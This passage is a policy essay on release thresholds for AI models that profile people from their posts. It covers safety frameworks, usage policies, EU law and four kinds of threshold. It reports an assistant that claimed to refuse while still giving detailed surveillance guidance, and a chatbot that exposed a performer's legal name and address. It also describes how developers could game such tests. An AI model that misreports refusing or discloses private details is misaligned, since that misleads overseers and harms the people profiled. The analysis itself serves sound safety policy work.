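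Google's threshold for harmful manipulation comes closest to covering profiling. Google DeepMind (2025) added it, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still labels it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, adding to expected harm on a severe scale. Good profiles might help a model do that, but a model that only uncovered people's secrets would stay below the threshold because it wouldn't have changed anyone's beliefs or behaviour.

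The European Union's code of practice has a similar gap. It counts personalised targeting among the means of harmful manipulation, so it covers profiling as one step towards influencing people. Developers following the code must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and could add profiling there without a change to the code. Omissions from company frameworks tend to spread because, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out, these frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

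The frameworks omit profiling partly because they are meant for catastrophes. OpenAI tracks a capability only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Profiling is plausibly dangerous, and evaluators can measure at least the part that concerns checkable facts. The harm is often irreversible, because a victim can't take back a secret once a blackmailer knows it. The danger is also partly novel, since investigators have always been able to look into one person, but not everyone in a country.

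Profiling probably does not meet OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If profiling helped fraudsters take 10,000 dollars from each of a million people, the total would be ten billion dollars, well below the threshold. A government that used a model to find and imprison thousands of its critics might cause harm that severe, though the model would be one contributor among many.

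Google's lower tier, "tracked capability levels", suits profiling better. These levels are for harm that is significant but not severe, and they call for proportionate safeguards. So far they cover weapons and misaligned models, but Google leaves room to add others.

### What developers forbid, and what models refuse

Usage policies go further than the frameworks. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 forbid customers from classifying people by their behaviour or personal traits, and list profiling and inferring sensitive attributes as examples. Anthropic's policy of the same year forbids scoring people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent. A ban gives the company grounds to close an account, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how well the model performs the forbidden task.

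The privacy tests in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, have mostly measured propensity, or how a model tends to behave. When OpenAI released its search agent, deep research, in February 2025, it recognised in the system card that the agent could collect scattered facts about a person. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for information such as a private person's home address, and tested how often it followed those rules. It did not test how complete a dossier the agent could compile for someone who got round them.

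The evidence on refusals is mixed. Lin, Pi and colleagues, in *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, say that mainstream commercial assistants often refuse requests that look like doxxing, or publishing someone's private details. But in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, Hussain (2026) reports that ChatGPT's public website gave substantive guidance in response to 33 of 55 plain requests for help with surveillance between March and May 2026. The requests also covered topics such as hidden microphones and censorship, and they weren't a representative sample, so this 60 per cent rate isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps with profiling.

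Wording probably explains much of the difference. "Find out everything about this woman" sounds like stalking, whereas a request for software that matches accounts across platforms sounds like a programming job. Hussain also found that ChatGPT could say it was refusing and still give detailed instructions in the same answer. A test that looked only for refusal wording would count those answers as safe.

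Chatbots sometimes reveal personal information without persistent prompting. CyberScoop reports that xAI's chatbot Grok revealed the legal name and address of an adult film performer who had used a stage name since 2012. She said her legal name had not been public before, and that other AI tools then spread her details across the internet.

### What the law already forbids

European data protection law gives extra protection to information about health, sexual orientation, political opinions, religion and a few other matters. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 that this protection also covers information that reveals such things indirectly. Lithuania required certain officials to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. The Court reasoned that publishing a partner's name counts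 as processing sensitive data because the name can reveal someone's sexual orientation.

By that reasoning, a model's guess that someone is gay or votes for the opposition is sensitive data too. An exception covers information that people have plainly made public themselves, but applying it to something the person never wrote would be hard to justify. The protected list also leaves out much of what a criminal would want to know, such as the fact that the woman on night shifts has lost money and hidden it from her husband. Ordinary data protection rules still cover her, but they exempt purely personal activity, which might include a former partner privately using a chatbot to read her posts.

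The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, where this distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans social scoring, which means rating people over time by their behaviour or by known, inferred or predicted personal traits, and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. An employer who rejected an applicant because a model had judged her old forum posts disagreeable could come close to social scoring.

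These laws restrain employers, campaigns and platforms, which can be identified and sued, but do little about a fraud ring abroad. They also leave gaps for the state. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* finds that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to analyse vast amounts of public and private data, almost entirely in secret, and that the British government keeps exempting its agencies from many rules. A threshold for releasing models has to be judged mainly by how well it would restrain those the law doesn't reach.

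### A fixed accuracy

The simplest threshold would be a score on an agreed test. A regulator might require safeguards for any model that correctly infers at least 85 per cent of the personal attributes of a panel of consenting volunteers. The test needs people whose true attributes are known, and posts that the model hasn't memorised.

Published results for GPT-5 fall on both sides of the 85 per cent line. It scored 80 per cent on the invented writers of SynthPAI with a single prompt, and 90 per cent when Du and colleagues put it inside their AutoProfiler system. A developer could therefore stay below the line, deliberately or not, by testing only with the single prompt. Anthropic (2026) admitted that some evaluations in its first year of risk testing had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought this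 had made little difference, but a better method raised GPT-5's profiling score by ten points. The rule would have to specify the best method known, and somebody would have to keep it up to date.

Average accuracy across all attributes also hides large differences between them. GPT-4 inferred Reddit users' sex far more accurately than their income. A model could reach a threshold based on the average mainly by inferring facts that anyone would notice.

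For personality, the line would be a correlation. GPT-4 crossed a line of 0.3 in 2023, but older word-counting software had done so years before, so a model could cross it without giving anybody a new ability. No sound test on public posts has found a correlation of 0.5, though weaker correlations already help a fraudster who targets only the people ranked highest. A fixed score is easy to check and explain, so it is a reasonable trigger for further tests, but I would not use it to decide whether to deploy a model.

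It is too loosely tied to harm to settle whether a model should be released.

### Parity with a professional at lower cost

The second kind of threshold compares the model with a professional. Google already uses one for AI research. A model reaches the highest level in Google's framework when it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". For profiling, the line could be drawn where an agent answers as many questions about consenting volunteers as a professional investigator does, for a tenth of the price.

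The test requires hiring investigators and giving them and the language model agent the same questions to work on at several budgets. Paleka and colleagues have run a small version, and their agent passed. It matched the investigators' score at a cost of $16, compared with $284 for the investigators.

By their figures, a full dossier cost about $100 with the agent. By hand it would cost $2,160, based on the volunteers' estimate of 30 hours and the average rate of $72 an hour that Antipov gives. A million dollars would then buy 10,000 dossiers from the agent or about 460 from people. The table lists this comparison with two others, the last based on how long Du and colleagues took to work through Twitter accounts themselves.

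| Product | Bought for $1 million with AI | Bought for $1 million by hand | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dossier | 10,000 | 463 | 22 |
| Investigator's score on set questions | 62,500 people | 3,521 people | 18 |
| Profile of one Twitter account | 1.7 million | 33,333 | 51 |

All three ratios are above ten, but they aren't equally reliable. If a professional could write an equally good dossier in less than 14 hours, instead of the 30 the volunteers guessed, the first ratio would drop below ten and the agent would fail. Only the middle row compares equal scores, and it relies on seven volunteers. A regulator should base the rule on a comparison of equal scores and pay for one with more volunteers.

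The agent reduces the number of people needed as well as the cost. To compile 10,000 dossiers by hand in a year, a ministry would need about 170 full-time investigators, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist. With the agent, it would need a few engineers. For a stalker, the difference between $2,160 and $100 matters only if he can't find $2,160. A ratio doesn't distinguish between these two cases, so the threshold mainly concerns profiling in bulk.

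The more plausible way for a developer to game the comparison is to test the model without search tools that any customer could add. A developer could also hire mediocre investigators, but this is unlikely because it would weaken the case for deployment.

 Excellent investigators with plenty of time would also help a developer who hoped to see the model fall short.

A subtler problem is that the human baseline changes over time. As professional investigators adopt AI agents, the gap between agent and investigator will shrink towards zero, and a developer could report that its model no longer beats the professionals. Google avoids this in its misuse thresholds by measuring extra harm against a world without generative AI. A profiling test should likewise have the investigators work without AI.

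Parity also has little to say about personality or hidden worries, because no profession is known to be good at reading them from posts.

### Precision at population scale

A precision threshold would be based on how often the model is right about the people it flags when it is run on everybody. For example, safeguards might become compulsory once at least half of the people a model flags as problem gamblers really are, assuming that 2 per cent of the population are problem gamblers.

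Suppose the model finds 80 per cent of the gamblers. To meet the standard, it can wrongly flag at most one in 61 unaffected people, whereas the detector in the earlier example wrongly flagged one in ten. Evaluators can estimate both rates from volunteers, but they need many of them. If the model flagged none of 182 unaffected volunteers, evaluators could be 95 per cent confident that it met the standard. But a model that wrongly flags one in a hundred unaffected people, comfortably within the limit, would probably flag at least one of the 182, and confirming that it met the standard would then take roughly a thousand people.

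The burden of proof therefore matters, because if safeguards depend on proof that a model has crossed the line, a developer can avoid them by running a study too small to provide it. OpenAI has used the opposite standard for cyberattacks. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, a model it was about to release, and the company treated this as a reason to act. Applied to profiling, that standard would give developers a motive to run large studies, since a small one could never clear a model. It would also impose safeguards on some harmless models. Anthropic has found that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds, for AI research, takes more subjective judgement than it would like.

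In theory, the best depression detector in the 2025 eRisk competition would narrowly pass at a realistic base rate, though it was trained software rather than a chatbot. No result for debts, loneliness or gullibility is good enough to compare with any deployment line.

The bigger weakness of a high-precision threshold is that it marks the point where a model becomes useful to a careful blackmailer or a secret police force, while fraudsters can profit from much less accurate lists. A developer could also make a model pass or fail by changing how confident it must be before it flags someone, so the rule has to apply at every confidence cut-off. I think the threshold is worth having for a few characteristics that get people persecuted, such as sexual orientation or support for a banned party, but isn't worth much for others.

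### Measured uplift in harm

The last kind of threshold measures the main concern directly: how much more harm people can do with the model. Google DeepMind (2026) shows what such a test can look like for manipulation. The researchers measured participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned each participant to a model told to steer them, a model without that explicit instruction, or material with no AI involved. Afterwards they measured attitudes again and looked at what participants did.

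A profiling version could follow the charity experiment outlined earlier. The line might be a rise of five percentage points in how often the model succeeds. No published result comes close to that. In the large political experiments, personal details added less than one point, and the phishing trials didn't separate the effect of a good profile from that of a well-written email.

That could mean profiles add little, or that the trials gave the model the wrong details. A threshold of this kind is easiest to pass with a weak experiment, because a test on 100 people will almost never show a clear rise of five points. The rule would have to fix the number of participants beforehand, which for the charity experiment was calculated at over 1,500 in each group.

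Ethics also limits what such a trial can show. No ethics committee will let researchers blackmail or stalk people, and an experiment would not capture the harm a government ministry does by making its critics afraid to post. A small measured uplift would therefore be only weak evidence that a model is safe to deploy, though a large one would still be a strong reason to hold it back.

### Should developers test for this as they do for cyberattacks?

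Paleka and colleagues want AI companies to treat intrusive investigation of ordinary people as a priority risk. According to 爱范儿, they call on companies to assess this risk before releasing a model, as companies already do for cyberattacks.

Profiling people resembles finding software flaws in most respects. Both abilities have honest uses, both can be scored against paid professionals, and both are dangerous largely because a model can do cheaply and in bulk what an expert could already do. But a software maker can fix a flaw and send everyone the repair, while nobody can erase ten years of forum posts, since copies survive and relatives have posted things too. This difference favours testing for profiling early, even though the worst cyberattack would do more damage than the worst dossier.

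Developers can't remove a model's ability to infer things about people without ruining the model. A model that can explain why a character in a novel is lying can also infer that a stranger is hiding something from her husband. A rule against the ability itself would therefore be a mistake, but a threshold can require safeguards on use, as thresholds for cyberattacks do without requiring that models be unable to program. Some of what the dossier agent did is also easy to distinguish from reading. Paleka and colleagues mention that it guessed web addresses under a site's domain and worked out time zones from the timestamps that programmers leave on their code. A monitor can watch for a run of steps like these aimed at one private person, even if each step looks innocent.

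A blanket refusal to analyse other people's posts would also harm honest users. Reuters Institute's *How BBC Eye built a multi-agent AI system* describes how journalists used a team of AI agents called Haystack to sift thousands of Russian social media posts for an investigation into nationalist vigilantes. Such a refusal would have stopped them. Developers could give vetted users more freedom, and in 2024 Anthropic planned a tiered system in which partners qualify by their trustworthiness and the benefit of their work. But vetting could exclude some honest users and admit dangerous ones. The BBC would pass easily, while a freelance reporter in a country that jails reporters might not, and that country's interior ministry could easily document its credentials.

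The objection from open-weight models is harder to answer. Anyone can run one privately and remove its refusals, so a developer that restricts its own model may only be sending people who want to misuse it to an open-weight one. Google and OpenAI both address this in their frameworks. Google reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing one more probably adds little risk. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

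That reasoning is sound for a skilled fraud ring. But if every developer follows it, none will add safeguards, because each can point to the others. It also overlooks people like the jealous former partner, who may give up if a model refuses. Open models also trail the best ones, so safeguards on the leading models delay misuse of the newest abilities by some months. That delay is worth having if platforms use it to restrict bulk collection of posts.

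A model that is bad at profiling can still hurt people if an employer or an official believes its profiles. A capability threshold can't prevent this, because it restricts only models that are good at profiling. Laws on how institutions may use profiles are the right tool, and the European bans are a start.

### Matching the response to the concern

Of the four thresholds, parity at lower cost seems the best trigger for ordinary safeguards. It takes account of what people could do before, somebody has shown that the test is feasible, and it measures the change that matters most, which is price. The others fit around it roughly like this:

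| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| The model scores well on a fixed test of attribute inference | Run the costlier tests; refuse requests that show an intent to harm |
| An agent matches investigators at a tenth of the cost | Refuse dossiers on private people without their consent; limit how many people one account can look into; monitor for bulk use |
| The model picks out members of a persecuted group with high precision | Allow bulk analysis of other people's posts only for verified users |
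| A trial shows a large uplift in harm, and testers can get round the safeguards | Delay the release until the safeguards hold |

Today's models belong in the second row if a larger study confirms the published results for Paleka and colleagues' agent.

Refusals and rate limits work against different people. Suppose an assistant lets each account look into five private people a month. Someone who wanted 10,000 dossiers in a month would need 2,000 accounts, which is expensive to arrange and fairly easy to spot. A stalker needs only one account and one name, so the limit won't stop him, but a refusal can. Refusing him is difficult because he can say he is looking for a lost cousin. An assistant could reasonably help him get a message to the cousin while declining to give an address.

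Monitoring has caught some organised misuse. Hussain reports that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it had traced to China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to debug a tool that watches social media for human rights protests. A limit on the number of people looked up would have missed these users because they wanted help with code rather than profiles.

Most individual requests are much harder to judge. Suppose one in a thousand people who ask about somebody's posts means harm, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the rest. It will flag about 55 innocent users for every one who means harm. Banning everyone it flags would be unfair, and having staff read all the flagged conversations would be intrusive too, since many of the innocent users will have pasted in their own posts. A layered system like the one Anthropic designed for requests about dangerous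 weapons might reduce these errors. A model that needs little compute scans the traffic, and a more capable one examines whatever seems suspicious. For profiling, the second model should examine an account's requests over weeks, looking for patterns such as questions about the debts of 200 strangers.

Delaying release is the strongest response, and developers do use it. GovAI recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, though Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Other commitments are vaguer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary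 on the 2025 version, criticizes the framework for not specifying the response to its highest level, "Critical".

Delaying a hosted model because of profiling alone would seldom be worthwhile at present. Models already on sale can do the profiling, and the developer can tighten refusals and limits after release if misuse is worse than expected. The developer can't tighten them on open weights that people have already downloaded, so the decision to publish is the only lasting safeguard. Before publishing, the developer should run the parity test with refusals removed and search tools attached, and compare the result with the best open model already available. Holding the new model back protects nobody if it is no cheaper or better at finding people. But if it cuts the price of a usable profile by a factor of ten, the developer should wait at least until platforms and regulators have had time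 to respond.
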